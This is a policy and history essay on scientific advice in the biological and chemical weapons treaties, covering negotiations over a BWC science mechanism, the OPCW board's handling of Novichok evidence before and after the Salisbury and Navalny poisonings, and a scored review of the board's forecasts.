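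Russia wanted to drop the paragraph. Its delegate argued that the nominating government should be responsible for checking its own expert, and that members might otherwise use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. India, which mentioned similar worries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, suggested making declarations voluntary. France proposed that experts file them before their appointment, so that governments could object in time. Britain suggested letting the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who filed a false or incomplete declaration.

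The French and British proposals would address much of Meyer's objection without a system of punishment. Experts also have their own reasons to be honest. Guthrie, who has filed such declarations himself, wrote that a false one could damage an expert's reputation and lose them future roles and funding (CBW Events). These incentives work best for ordinary commercial and professional interests. They would do little to make a scientist disclose a weapons programme that their government had ordered them to conceal, so such a rule would not have exposed Biopreparat.

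Members must also settle how to replace an expert who leaves. In February, some delegates wanted the nominating country to choose a successor, but many others thought this would make the experts look like government representatives. By August, the draft called for the review conference to approve up to ten reserve candidates in advance. On the last day of the August session, delegates agreed to let member states meet informally to choose a replacement, which would avoid the cost of a formal meeting.

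States have not agreed on how far the panel's membership should reflect different regions and include both men and women. When the subject came up on 18 August, only the United States opposed any reference to either. Regional balance affects what the experts know as well as whether the process is fair. Uganda's delegate made this point at the closing meeting, saying that the country has many disease outbreaks and that it would be strange for a panel to discuss them without Ugandan scientists, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama argued that vulnerabilities in Latin America differ from those in Africa or Europe.

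### Annual reports or five-yearly ones

States disagreed most sharply about how often the science mechanism should report, and to whom. Britain, Germany, Panama, Singapore and others wanted reports every year, while Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted the findings to go to the review conference held every five years.

Britain's delegate argued that scientific advice would lose much of its value if the experts saved up five annual reports for a single conference. Panama compared the mechanism with the separate plan for cooperation between members, under which nobody would expect to wait five years for a project to be approved. Germany said frequent reporting was the whole purpose of the mechanism. The polio experiment supports them, because a committee reporting only to full review conferences would have had no agreed way to deliver its assessment before 2006. An annual report could have reached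 governments in 2003 at the latest.

Russia's main argument was that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the review conference, and that members had not changed the article. But the article requires members to consider new science at the conference and does not forbid them to consider it between conferences, as they had already done at the 2019 meeting of experts. Russia and Cuba also objected to what they saw as duplication, since the draft called for both annual reports and a consolidated report before each conference. Iran wanted the committee's work to reach governments only through the Review Group, which would advise the conference.

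There are more practical reasons for the five-yearly approach. All members accept that the review conference can make decisions about the treaty, but they disagree about how much power the annual Meeting of States Parties should have. A yearly report might achieve little if the meeting cannot act on it. Some delegates complained in February that the draft already asked for too many reports, and several delegations have only one person available most of the time. A longer cycle would also give the experts time to tell a lasting trend from a passing one.

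These are good reasons to keep annual reports short, but not to do without them. A government that learns of a danger can tighten its own laws or prepare its laboratories without waiting for a collective decision. Without annual reports, countries with strong scientific services may still learn of the danger, but those that depend on the mechanism would have to wait.

The debate on 18 August also went wrong because of a simple misunderstanding. The draft said the committee would prepare an annual report "for consideration by the Review Conference", with that phrase in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed. Meyer asked whether delegates could remove the brackets, and nobody objected. South Korea, France and Panama then said they had misunderstood what they were accepting, and South Korea explained that it had thought the phrase itself would go. Britain said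 it had not supported the phrase either and had failed to object in time. Delegates took so long to undo the decision that Meyer complained of losing half an hour for nothing.

Niger's delegate had meanwhile proposed a compromise of annual reports during the cycle and a consolidated one in the year before the conference. A smaller group led by Pakistan reached a similar arrangement the next day. Under this draft, the Review Group would report to the member states every year, and the review conference would consider a five-year compilation, according to CBW Events. Negotiators accepted the three paragraphs concerned.

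Supporters of annual reporting got most of what they wanted, because governments would receive findings while they were still current. Russia and its allies kept a formal role for the review conference and a route through the Review Group. The compromise leaves open what members could do together in response to an annual report, because Meyer had deferred discussion of the annual meeting's powers. "Compilation" may also mean only five reports bound together, which would be less useful to a conference than a new assessment of how the field had changed since the previous conference.

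### How consensus shapes the talks

The working group can adopt its report only if no member objects. Delegates have marked passages they accepted in formal meetings in green and those they accepted informally in yellow, but even green text is provisional until the whole report is agreed, as Meyer reminded them on 20 August. He expected some delegations to reopen green passages in December, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

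This allows members to hold up one subject to gain ground on another. On 18 August, Russia's delegate repeatedly refused to confirm wording on the science mechanism that had caused no trouble in informal talks, because other delegations had not confirmed a paragraph elsewhere in the document. The science mechanism is also tied to the plan for cooperation and assistance, and negotiators have been arranging the two texts to mirror each other. That plan involves much older disputes about sanctions and export controls, so a government could block the report over trade even if it accepts all the wording on the science mechanism.

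In the sessions leading up to August, Russia and Iran had raised objections, while most other delegations broadly supported the direction of the talks. The United States was also alone in its position on several points. Because decisions require consensus, any one of these governments can block them, whatever its reasons.

Requiring consensus also has advantages. A mechanism that all members had accepted would be harder for any of them to ignore, which matters because biological weapons policy depends heavily on what governments do at home. The danger is that the same rule could be applied to the scientists' own work. If every expert had to agree before a warning could appear, a government could suppress it through a single compliant nominee. Some delegates wanted the experts to adopt reports by consensus, though many of them accepted that a report could set out conflicting opinions. Speakers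 at an August event that UNIDIR helped to organise said that recording dissent is often more useful than hiding it.

A further risk is that the mechanism could lapse. On 18 August, delegates accepted that each review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate, but left open whether that decision would require consensus. Some had earlier preferred to let the mechanism continue until a conference decided to end it. If renewal required consensus, a government that disliked the reports could end the mechanism by withholding its agreement.

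By the end of the August session, delegates had marked 93.5 per cent of the draft in green or yellow. The remainder included the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, so the percentage is a poor measure of how close they were to a deal. According to UNODA, the final session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 and the annual Meeting of States Parties for 14 to 16 December. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to strengthen the treaty and warned that a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe "from which the world might never recover" (The Brussels Times). The working group had not yet adopted its report.

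Even if it does, the 2027 review conference will have to approve the plan. Meyer wanted that conference to be able to put parts of the plan into effect immediately, because if it only began another process, the plan might have to wait for the next conference in 2032. If the mechanism starts work after the 2027 conference, its first annual report is unlikely to appear before 2028.

Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was hopeful, but that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Guthrie doubted that many governments would then pay for four more years of talks. He had heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, where science advice would not be tied to a plan for cooperation and assistance. Without a mechanism, members could still separately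 adopt the more modest measures in the working group's October 2025 draft. These encourage governments to scan for new dangers voluntarily and ask the treaty's small support unit to gather experts' views within its existing budget. Whether or not members did so, the governments that can already afford to look for new dangers would still do most of that work.

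## The Novichok nerve agents and the problem of missing evidence

A standing board of scientists can miss a danger even after discussing it. In April 2011, the chemical treaty's Scientific Advisory Board considered a former Soviet chemist's claims about the Novichoks, a secret group of nerve agents. The board could not confirm the claims, and the treaty's Schedules stayed the same. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Member states added the agents to the Schedules in November 2019.

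The board had heard the warning but lacked the kind of evidence it usually accepted. Some governments could probably have supplied more evidence, but they had reasons to withhold it.

### What governments already knew

The Soviet Union developed the Novichoks during the Cold War in a secret programme called Foliant. Novichok is Russian for "newcomer", and the name covers several families of chemicals (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). Russia has consistently denied researching or producing them.

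Foreign diplomats negotiating the treaty got an early hint in October 1987, when the Soviet government invited some of them to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany. A Soviet general told the visitors that some "modernised types" of weapon were not on display, but insisted that his country had nothing that others lacked. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) points out that Foliant was advancing steadily at the time.

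Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who had worked in the programme, described it in the Russian press in September 1992, just after negotiators had finished the treaty's text. The authorities prosecuted him for revealing secrets but later dropped the case. He moved to the United States and in 2008 published *State Secrets*, a book that included what he said were the structures of several of the agents.

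Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about the programme by the 1990s but did not try to bring the agents into the treaty negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and spreading knowledge of a new weapon. The Trench says instead that the agents were left out because the diplomats did not have the information they needed. Both accounts could be true, because a few governments could have known about the agents without telling the other delegations.

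The US government also had sources beyond its own intelligence. In 1994, after Russia had given the United States data on its chemical weapons, a US Senate report criticized Russia for not being forthright and cited the accusations of dissident scientists. The historian Jonathan Tucker, whom The Trench quotes, wrote that Russian officials admitted to research on the new agents but argued that they had to declare only stockpiled weapons. If Tucker is right, American officials had an insider's account and a partial admission long before the board took up the subject.

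They still did not want to discuss it when Mirzayanov's book came out. In a leaked cable, the US State Department (2009) instructed its delegates to "avoid any substantive discussion" of the book at a meeting of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The US government was probably among those best placed to tell others whether Mirzayanov was right.

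### What the board reported in 2011 and 2012

The board reviewed the chemicals in Mirzayanov's book at its April 2011 session. The Russian chemist Anton Utkin, who disputes Britain's account of the Salisbury poisoning, quotes the board's finding that there had been "no confirmation of the author's claims".

In October 2012, the OPCW's scientific board completed its report for the Third Review Conference. In the summary's one sentence on the Novichoks, the board wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" for a technical assessment of the agents' existence and properties. In the same paragraph, it noted that the general-purpose criterion covered every chemical that might become a weapon. Some observers had proposed reviewing or amending the Schedules, but Stefan Mogl, the board's chair, told governments in March 2013 that the board had not recommended doing so.

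The board had grounds for caution. Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW official, explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that published descriptions of the agents were inconsistent and that no available information could verify any of them.

Elsewhere in the 2012 report, however, the board described the gap that made such agents dangerous. OPCW inspectors could not test for toxic chemicals outside the Schedules without sending samples to specialist laboratories, which the board called a weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. In remarks that the OPCW published, Mogl warned that a reference database strictly limited to listed chemicals might stop inspectors from recognising others. He also passed on the board's advice to prepare for an attack in which investigators could find no listed chemical. An attack much like this took place in Salisbury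 five years later. The board had foreseen the type of problem but had not tied it to the Novichoks, so governments had no particular reason to treat the gap or the agents as urgent.

The board dealt differently with incapacitants, drugs that security forces might use to knock people out. Russian forces used one in 2002 to end a siege at a Moscow theatre. Many people died, and The Trench reports that the authorities contributed to the deaths by refusing to tell doctors which drug it was. In 2012, the board said it would need technical information about specific candidate drugs before it could take its discussions further. It still recommended that the OPCW develop test methods and collect reference data, because inspectors might have to investigate an alleged attack.

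The evidence on incapacitants was better, because chemists had published research on them since the 1960s. But the board's reason for preparing applied equally to Novichoks. Its treatment of incapacitants shows that it could recommend preparing while important facts were missing.

### Why the evidence did not appear

Peer review works badly for a secret weapon. In ordinary chemistry, the board can rely on it because scientists publish their methods and results and other scientists check them. But Russian chemists who published risked prosecution, as Mirzayanov had found. Western defence laboratories had the same reasons for silence as their governments. Civilian chemists had little reason to make and test a dangerous poison for which the board later found no established peaceful use.

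Scientists would therefore have published very little about Novichoks whether or not Mirzayanov was telling the truth, so the lack of papers was almost no evidence either way. Missing papers count against a claim only if someone would probably have written them had the claim been true. The board said that it had "insufficient" information, not that the agents were imaginary, but a diplomat could easily have concluded that there was nothing to act on.

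Russian scientists may have been producing new data on the agents in secret while the board was looking for such data in journals. McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* (2021) describes an investigation by Bellingcat, a non-governmental group, which alleged that two Russian institutes had led continued research on Novichoks since 2010.

The lack of evidence then helped to sustain itself. Without data, the board offered no assessment, and no government proposed a change to the Schedules. Because the agents were unlisted, governments had no specific duty to declare work on them, and the OPCW had less reason to collect reference data. In 2018, Channel 4's *Does the UK's case against Russia stack up* reported that experts still had no agreed definition of a Novichok and that no government had ever offered information about them, which had made it impossible for the OPCW to list them.

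The governments that kept silent deserve more of the blame than the board does. Its scientists had no intelligence service and no power to propose a listing, and they described the published evidence accurately. But they could also have said what was missing, who might have it, and how serious the consequences would be if the claims were true. They could have suggested that the Director-General ask governments for information in confidence. Ahmet Üzümcü, who was already Director-General in 2011, did ask member states about new nerve agents in 2018. He might have received few answers in 2011, but asking would have taken little effort. Some AI developers have since chosen to strengthen their safeguards when they cannot rule a danger out, rather than wait for proof of it.

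### Salisbury and the request for information

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The agent also harmed two police officers. British experts identified it as a Novichok, and on 13 March the British government told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated. Russia rejected the accusation.

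An OPCW team collected its own samples, and the laboratories it uses confirmed the British result in April. According to the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (2018), a British representative then told the Council that the OPCW had clearly verified the finding of a Novichok. The OPCW's own report, Kelle notes, confirmed that the chemical matched the one Britain had named but did not call it a Novichok.

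On 2 May, Üzümcü asked member states for information on new types of nerve agent. He also asked the board for advice, telling it to take guidance from the chemicals it had reviewed in 2011. On 30 June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fell ill in nearby Amesbury after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Sturgess, who had sprayed it on her wrists, died just over a week later. Rowley survived. The board delivered its advice on 3 July.

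The board had found little new in the open literature. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), it still had no experimental data on some of the chemicals and almost no information on their toxicity. It nevertheless identified the relevant families of chemicals. It recommended that the OPCW obtain reference data and the ability to detect the agents in the field, and that inspectors have protective equipment, training and medical treatments. It also advised considering a change to the Schedules and urged governments to share what they knew without helping anyone make the agents.

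The published evidence had barely improved since 2012, but laboratories had confirmed the identity of a chemical used in a real attack, which left no doubt that at least one such agent existed. The Director-General had also asked for advice on the subject, which governments could no longer avoid. It would be unfair to expect the board to have been as confident before the attack. Even so, much of its advice in 2018 did not depend on knowing exactly how toxic each chemical was. The board could have recommended confidential information-sharing and better detection in 2012, because the claims were plausible and the potential harm was severe.

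### How member states changed the Schedules

The treaty has a simplified procedure for changing the Schedules that, unlike an ordinary amendment, does not require governments to ratify the change. A member state must propose the change. The Director-General then evaluates it, and the Executive Council recommends for or against it. Members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none do, it stands. If even one objects, the matter goes to the Conference of the States Parties. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members.

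Kelle points out that nothing could begin without a formal request from a member state, which some governments did not fully understand at first. In April 2018, Russia asked the Director-General to prepare a draft decision, and Italy wanted the Secretariat to work with industry and the board on proposals. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made the formal request in October, proposing to add two large families of Novichoks. Kelle dates the request to 16 October, while Costanzi and Koblentz give 25 October.

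Russia submitted a rival package on 30 November, which included agents that it denied ever having developed. Its five parts covered:

- narrower selections from each of the two families in the joint proposal, which made up two of the parts;
- one further Novichok that Mirzayanov had described;
- two families of a different type of nerve agent, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons;
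- a group of 14 other chemicals.

On 14 January 2019, the Council backed the joint proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. On 25 February, the Council declined to recommend the Russian package, largely because the Secretariat had concluded that the group of 14 did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the first decision on 9 April and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the Conference.

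Several governments suggested that the board study the two texts and help find a compromise, but the board had no authority to propose one. Russia offered to merge the proposals, but the sponsors of the joint text refused. In September, Russia dropped the group of 14. The Conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus, the first time members had changed the Schedules. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* (2019), dates the adoption to 28 November, but the decisions are dated 27 November.

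Sources also disagree about when the change took effect. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives 7 June. The OPCW's date is correct, because under the treaty the change took effect 180 days after the Director-General notified members on 10 December 2019.

Adoption came about eight and a half years after the board's first discussion and nearly 21 months after the Salisbury poisoning. The time divides as follows:

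| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Board's first discussion (April 2011) to the Salisbury poisoning (4 March 2018) | Nearly 7 years |
| Salisbury poisoning to the first formal proposal (October 2018) | About 7½ months |
| First formal proposal to adoption (27 November 2019) | About 13 months |
| Adoption to entry into force (7 June 2020) | Just over 6 months |

Most of the delay came before anyone had made a proposal. Once the procedure began, politics slowed it more than science did. The Council accepted the joint proposal within three months. Without Russia's objection, the change would have become final in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around October. The objection delayed the change by nearly eight months, but it also led to a broader amendment that every government could accept.

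Practical measures took longer still. Governments had until 2 October 2020 to submit their first annual declarations covering the new chemicals. The Council approved reference data for some of these chemicals in March 2021, three years after Salisbury.

### The case for leaving the Schedules alone

The board was right that the general-purpose criterion already banned Novichoks. Listing them in 2012 would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because a government willing to poison someone abroad with a banned weapon would presumably also leave it out of a declaration.

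The criterion made the Salisbury attack illegal, but a listing would still have had practical value. The Trench reports that Russia seems to believe it need not declare anything outside the Schedules. On that reading, Russia could deny the programme without filing a false declaration. The Schedules also guide what laboratories and inspectors prepare for. British experts identified the Salisbury agent within days, but many countries have no laboratory that could have done so. The criterion also gave doctors no guidance on what to look for, and the British briefing note for emergency departments that the board cited dates from July 2018, after both poisonings.

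Governments also had reason to fear that listing the agents would spread knowledge of them. This argument was strong in the early 1990s, when few people outside the Soviet programme knew anything about the agents, but it weakened when Mirzayanov published his book in 2008. A would-be poisoner could still have used an official list to learn which of several conflicting accounts to believe, a risk governments accepted when they agreed to list the agents in 2019.

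But they could have prepared without publishing anything. Members of the board sign secrecy agreements, and the OPCW had not released the board's 2018 advice on the agents by April 2020, when Costanzi and Koblentz wrote about it. Governments could have given the Secretariat reference data confidentially years earlier. The danger of spreading knowledge was a good reason to keep the agents off a public list, but it does not explain why so little preparation happened in private.

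Published accounts of the Novichok agents also disagreed. Utkin compares statements by three former Soviet chemists, Mirzayanov, Vladimir Uglev and Leonid Rink, who contradicted one another about what the name Novichok referred to and whether Mirzayanov knew the structures at all. A reference work also gives a different structure from Mirzayanov's for the agent reportedly used in the Salisbury attack. Utkin writes to cast doubt on the British case, but Kelle, who does not share that aim, also found the literature inconsistent.

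These contradictions gave more reason to doubt the details than the programme itself. The Trench also notes that the chemists disagreed, but treats as established that the Soviet Union developed and field-tested such agents. A legal list, however, depends heavily on the details. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, some sources had described the 14 chemicals that Russia eventually withdrew as alternative versions of Novichoks. If member states had relied on published accounts in 2012, they might have listed the wrong chemicals and missed the right ones.

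Listing the chemicals by mistake would have had a small economic cost. The Secretariat found no industrial or commercial use for any of the chemicals in the two proposals. ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* reports that Australia's treaty authority consulted industry, found no past or present interest in the chemicals, and therefore expected no harm to the economy from listing them. A low cost usually justifies acting on weaker evidence, but governments also had to weigh the risk of confirming a recipe for a weapon.

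Together, these arguments make a fair case for leaving the Schedules unchanged in 2012, but they are a much weaker excuse for the lack of preparation. The board and the governments were deciding both whether to put particular chemicals on a public list and whether to prepare for an attack with them. Listing required accurate structures, whereas a credible possibility was enough to justify preparing, and the account by Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, provided that.

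### The Navalny poisoning and the limits of lists

The amended Schedules failed their first test within eleven weeks of taking effect. On 20 August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. Doctors treated him in Omsk until he moved to a Berlin hospital on 22 August. On 27 August, Russian officials said they had found no evidence of a deliberate crime. On 2 September, the German government announced that tests had found a Novichok, and laboratories in France and Sweden later confirmed the result.

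Germany asked the OPCW for help two days later. An OPCW team watched hospital staff take samples, which went to two of the organisation's designated laboratories. The OPCW published a summary of the results on 6 October. McLeish quotes the summary's conclusion that the poison resembled chemicals in two of the new Schedule 1 entries but "is not listed in the Annex on Chemicals".

Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of this kind of gap in April 2020, before the amendment took effect. One of the new entries covered a single agent but not its close relatives, and another family that Mirzayanov had described was missing. They wanted member states to add both groups, so that nobody could avoid the Schedules by making a slightly different chemical.

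Broader entries in the Schedules would help, but any entry will leave out some chemicals, and a weapons programme can work just outside one that is too narrow. An entry that is too broad may also cover chemicals with peaceful uses, which companies would then have to declare. Weapons programmes also benefit from slow updates to the Schedules, the first of which took about 20 months from formal proposal to entry into force. The OPCW's AI working group found in 2026 that many related chemicals remain outside the lists.

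The general-purpose criterion worked better because it covered the poison even though it was unlisted. In October 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians and one organisation over the attack. The laboratories also identified the agent without needing it to be listed. Their work on related chemicals after Salisbury probably helped, since the board had advised them in 2018 to prepare for close relatives of the new agents as well as the agents themselves. Preparing for a whole class of chemicals therefore seems to offer some protection against the next variant, which a list of known agents cannot do.

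Lists have a further weakness when the target is one person. The treaty's declarations and inspections work best against stockpiles and factories, but an assassin needs very little poison. Laboratories that make only small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine do not have to declare them. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar whose views appear in *The Unravelling* (2026), says the purpose of such poisonings is to kill the individual, "just like a bullet", and rejects the common idea that they are mainly meant to send a message. If he is right, inspectors in a system built to prevent chemical warfare are looking mostly for the wrong kind of programme. Kelle suggested that member states discuss whether they were willing to develop new tools to address attacks on individuals.

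The amendment also does not require a government to declare a facility that it dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists first developed the Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules if the buildings were gone by June 2020.

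## How the chemical board's forecasts turned out

The Novichoks are the board's best-known miss, but one case is a poor guide to how well its scientists forecast. Their five reports to review conferences, from 2003 to 2023, contain judgements on dozens of technologies. Many of these judgements are too vague to check, but some can be compared with later events.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct dismissals

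A correct forecast is either a hit or a correct dismissal, and a wrong one is either a miss or a false alarm. A hit is a warning that comes true. When reviewers call a risk low, the forecast is a correct dismissal if the danger never arrives and a miss if it does.

The hit rate, which is the share of actual dangers that a board warned about (hits divided by hits plus misses), is a fairer measure of its forecasts than how often it was right. Most new technologies never become weapons, so almost any board would score well on overall accuracy. Suppose reviewers examine 20 technologies and one of them leads to an attack. Reviewers who dismiss all 20 will be right 95% of the time but will miss the attack. The share of warnings that were false alarms also matters, since reviewers could get a perfect hit rate by warning about everything.

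Anyone scoring the forecasts must also decide what counts as a danger arriving. An attack is the clearest sign, but the board is supposed to notice new routes to weapons before anyone uses them, and a route can open years before an attack. The board also rarely gave dates, so later events can still change whether a warning or a dismissal counts as correct.

### The record from 2003 to 2023

The board first set out its views for the 2003 conference in an interim report, part of the OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2002). The board's 2012 report refers to several judgements from 2008. The verdicts below are as of December 2026.

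| Report | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 (interim) | Secret new agents may exist and would meet the criteria for Schedule 1 | Novichok attack in 2018; Novichoks added to Schedule 1 in 2019 | Hit, though unspecific |
| 2003 (interim) | No compelling need to change the Schedules yet | Members changed them only after an attack | Miss, though hedged |
| 2003 (interim) | New science speeds up the search for an agent but not the later stages of making a weapon | No known weapon contradicts this | Correct dismissal so far |
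| 2008 | Nanotechnology may have significant implications for the treaty | No known weapon; some uses in protection and detection | False alarm so far, if it was a warning |
| 2012 | Nanotechnology's risk is "currently regarded as low" | No known weapon | Correct dismissal so far |
| 2012 | No apparent advantage in making classic agents biologically | No known example | Correct dismissal so far |
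| 2012 | Larger drug-industry databases pose no greater risk | No known attack, but an AI model proposed toxic molecules in an experiment published in 2022 | Correct dismissal for attacks so far; miss for capability |
| 2012 | A new agent needs a major covert programme | Novichoks came from one; no small group is known to have developed a new agent | Correct dismissal of small groups so far |
| 2012 | Inspectors cannot identify unlisted chemicals on site | Attackers used unlisted nerve agents in 2018 and 2020 | Hit |
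| 2012 | Novichoks: too little evidence to assess | Novichok attack in 2018 | Miss |
| 2012 | Commercial spraying devices are "of concern" | No known attack with one | False alarm so far |
| 2012 | Munitions for riot control agents are a concern | Gas grenades on the battlefield in Ukraine | Partial hit |
| 2018 | AI could help people find ways to make toxic chemicals | Tools can now do part of the planning | Hit for capability |
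| 2018 | Unlisted chemicals could take the OPCW by surprise | Navalny poisoned with an unlisted Novichok in 2020 | Hit, but written after Salisbury |
| 2023 | AI may make it easier to design new toxic chemicals | No known attack | Too early to score |
| 2023 | Drones with facial recognition could release chemicals at chosen people | No known attack | Too early to score |

The board did best at resisting exaggerated fears. In the 2018 OPCW report, for example, it still rated the risk from nanotechnology low, despite much speculation in the 2000s about its use in weapons. The board pointed out that giving a patient a nanomedicine is very different from deploying a chemical weapon. It also knew of no case of anyone making a listed nerve or blister agent by biological means.

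The board was less accurate about industry. In 2012, it described biological production of bulk chemicals as a growing trend, driven partly by the rising cost of oil. Oil then became cheaper, and in 2018 the board reported that adoption had "fallen short of predictions" made at the previous review conference. Makers of flavours and fragrances were using biological methods more, but producers of bulk chemicals had less reason to switch. The board understood the technology well enough but did not foresee the fall in oil prices. The error did little harm, since it led the OPCW to expect more new kinds of factory than actually appeared.

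The board's first answer on secret weapons, in 2002, was arguably its best. The board said that it had no access to intelligence and could not speculate about new agents, but that they might exist. It encouraged governments to submit data on them and offered to assess whatever they sent. Ten years later, in its passage on the Novichoks, the board did not repeat this offer and said only that the published evidence was insufficient.

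The 2012 report was also inconsistent about the Novichoks. The board declined to say whether they existed, but treated them as real in its section on drug discovery. There it wrote that all the listed nerve agents, "plus the newer ones" in Mirzayanov's book, could be traced to old pesticide research. It used this as reassuring evidence that modern databases were an unlikely source of weapons.

### What attackers used after 2012

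Attackers have mostly used old chemical agents. Sarin, which killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, dates from the 1930s. Chlorine, dropped on Syrian towns from 2014, and sulfur mustard, which Islamic State made itself, were both used as weapons in the First World War. In February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by wiping VX, a nerve agent from the 1950s, on his face.

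These cases fit the board's doubts about nanotechnology and biological production, but they are fairly weak evidence because attackers tend to use what they already have or know how to make. A new method could be workable for years before anyone had a reason to prefer it.

The board's claim that a new agent would come from a large, covert state programme also holds up, since the Novichoks came from one. Islamic State managed without a state's chemical weapons programme, but it was copying a century-old agent. Even so, the claim was less reassuring than it sounded, because such a programme had already existed. Once a state has developed an agent, a few people can use a small amount of it decades later, however hard it was to invent.

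The board's warning about commercial sprayers is the clearest false alarm so far, though it may still come true. In the OPCW report of 2012, the board noted that the few armed groups to have released toxic chemicals had used crude devices, but it worried about sprayers and foggers built for farms. Attackers since then have instead used barrel bombs and home-made munitions, or spread the chemical on a door handle or with their bare hands. They have had plenty of opportunity to use sprayers, which have become much easier to buy. According to the OPCW report of 2023, demand for disinfection during the COVID-19 pandemic made portable electrostatic models more widely available than ever.

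The board's related concern about riot control agents was closer to what happened. In 2012, it had seen isolated reports of companies selling munitions that could carry large amounts of these agents over long distances. By 2018, it was also concerned about drones and other remote-controlled systems that could carry them, and pointed out that someone could refill such devices with something more harmful. The treaty bans the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare. In November 2024, the OPCW reported finding a riot control agent in a grenade shell and soil from a Ukrainian trench, and Ukrainian officials have described drones dropping such grenades. The board was only partly right, because these were small munitions and not the long-range systems it warned about in 2012.

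The assassinations showed that the board had assumed chemical weapons would be used on a large scale. In 2018, it judged that obtaining one toxin from natural sources would not suit a chemical weapons programme, which it said needs at least kilograms. That standard is reasonable for an army, but an assassin needs much less. In February 2026, Britain and four other European governments said that tests had found a frog toxin in samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. Russia denied poisoning him. If the five governments are right, the board's standard would have missed this use of a toxin.

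In the same 2018 report, the board noted in passing that a malicious user of biotechnology might not need the scale and quality that industry does. But it did not apply this point to its conclusions about toxins, several of which depended on how hard toxins are to make in quantity.

### The judgement about drug-industry databases

By 2012, drug companies had screened millions of compounds, and some people feared that the companies' databases contained prototypes for new poisons. In its summary for governments, the board wrote that these larger databases did not represent a "proportionally higher risk" than the smaller ones that existed before the treaty. In its detailed analysis, it wrote that they posed "no greater risk". The summary's wording allows for some increase in risk, as long as the risk grows more slowly than the databases, while the analysis rules out any increase.

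The board based its reasoning mostly on the quality of the data. Companies had generated nearly all the newer results in test tubes, and such results may not show what a chemical does in a living body. The older collections were much smaller, but researchers had tested a large share of those compounds on animals. The board added that every known nerve agent, and every drug seriously studied as an incapacitant, originated in research from the 1970s or earlier. It also repeated its view that turning a new poison into a weapon would take a major covert programme.

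This was sensible if the danger was that someone would look up a poison. A thief with a company's files would have had millions of entries and little idea which of them could kill a person. But the same report described software that tests virtual molecules against a computer model of a protein. Some of it was free online, and it ran on ordinary desktop computers. The board mentioned its use in designing better treatments for nerve agent poisoning, but left it out of the argument about databases and did not consider what a program might learn from the data.

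#### The drug-discovery demonstration

The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory helped reveal that possibility. It runs Spiez CONVERGENCE, a series of meetings on how advances in chemistry and biology might affect the weapons treaties. Members of the board take part, and Stefan Mogl, who chaired it in 2012 and 2013, worked at the laboratory, according to the OPCW record of his remarks. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to discuss how someone might misuse such tools.

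The company's scientists had not thought much about this before. To prepare their talk, they changed the goal of one of their models so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the model needed less than six hours to produce its tens of thousands of candidates, some of them new structures that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Urbina and colleagues, who did not make any of the molecules, published the experiment in 2022 but withheld the operational details.

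A predicted molecule is a long way from a weapon. The prediction may be wrong, because the model estimates toxicity from earlier results and nobody has tested the new chemical. The molecule may be unstable or too hard to make. Anyone using it would also need materials, skill, enough of the product and a way of exposing people to it. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but did not establish whether any particular candidate was toxic.

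This is close to what the board had expected in 2002. It wrote that advances in chemistry and biology might have considerably shortened the early stages of developing an agent, while leaving the later stages unaffected. It also said the threat depends on whether someone can turn a chemical into a weapon, as well as on how toxic it is. The model made one early stage much faster, but the experiment did not make the later stages easier.

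#### Was the board wrong?

No known weapon has come from one of the databases or from a model trained on one, so the board was right about them if its forecast is judged only by whether an attack followed. But the board's job is to give governments time before an attack, so it makes more sense to judge the forecast by whether a new capability appeared, and by that standard the board missed something important.

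However, the board has a good defence, because a report to a review conference has to last only until the next one. In 2012, few chemists were using the kind of AI that made the demonstration possible, and the board later dated the surge in published research to 2015 onwards. By 2018, it had recognised that AI could help people find ways to make toxic chemicals. The judgement on databases was therefore still reasonable when the board next reported, and the board had already begun to revise it. The 2012 judgement would have been a more serious problem if governments had still been relying on it in 2022.

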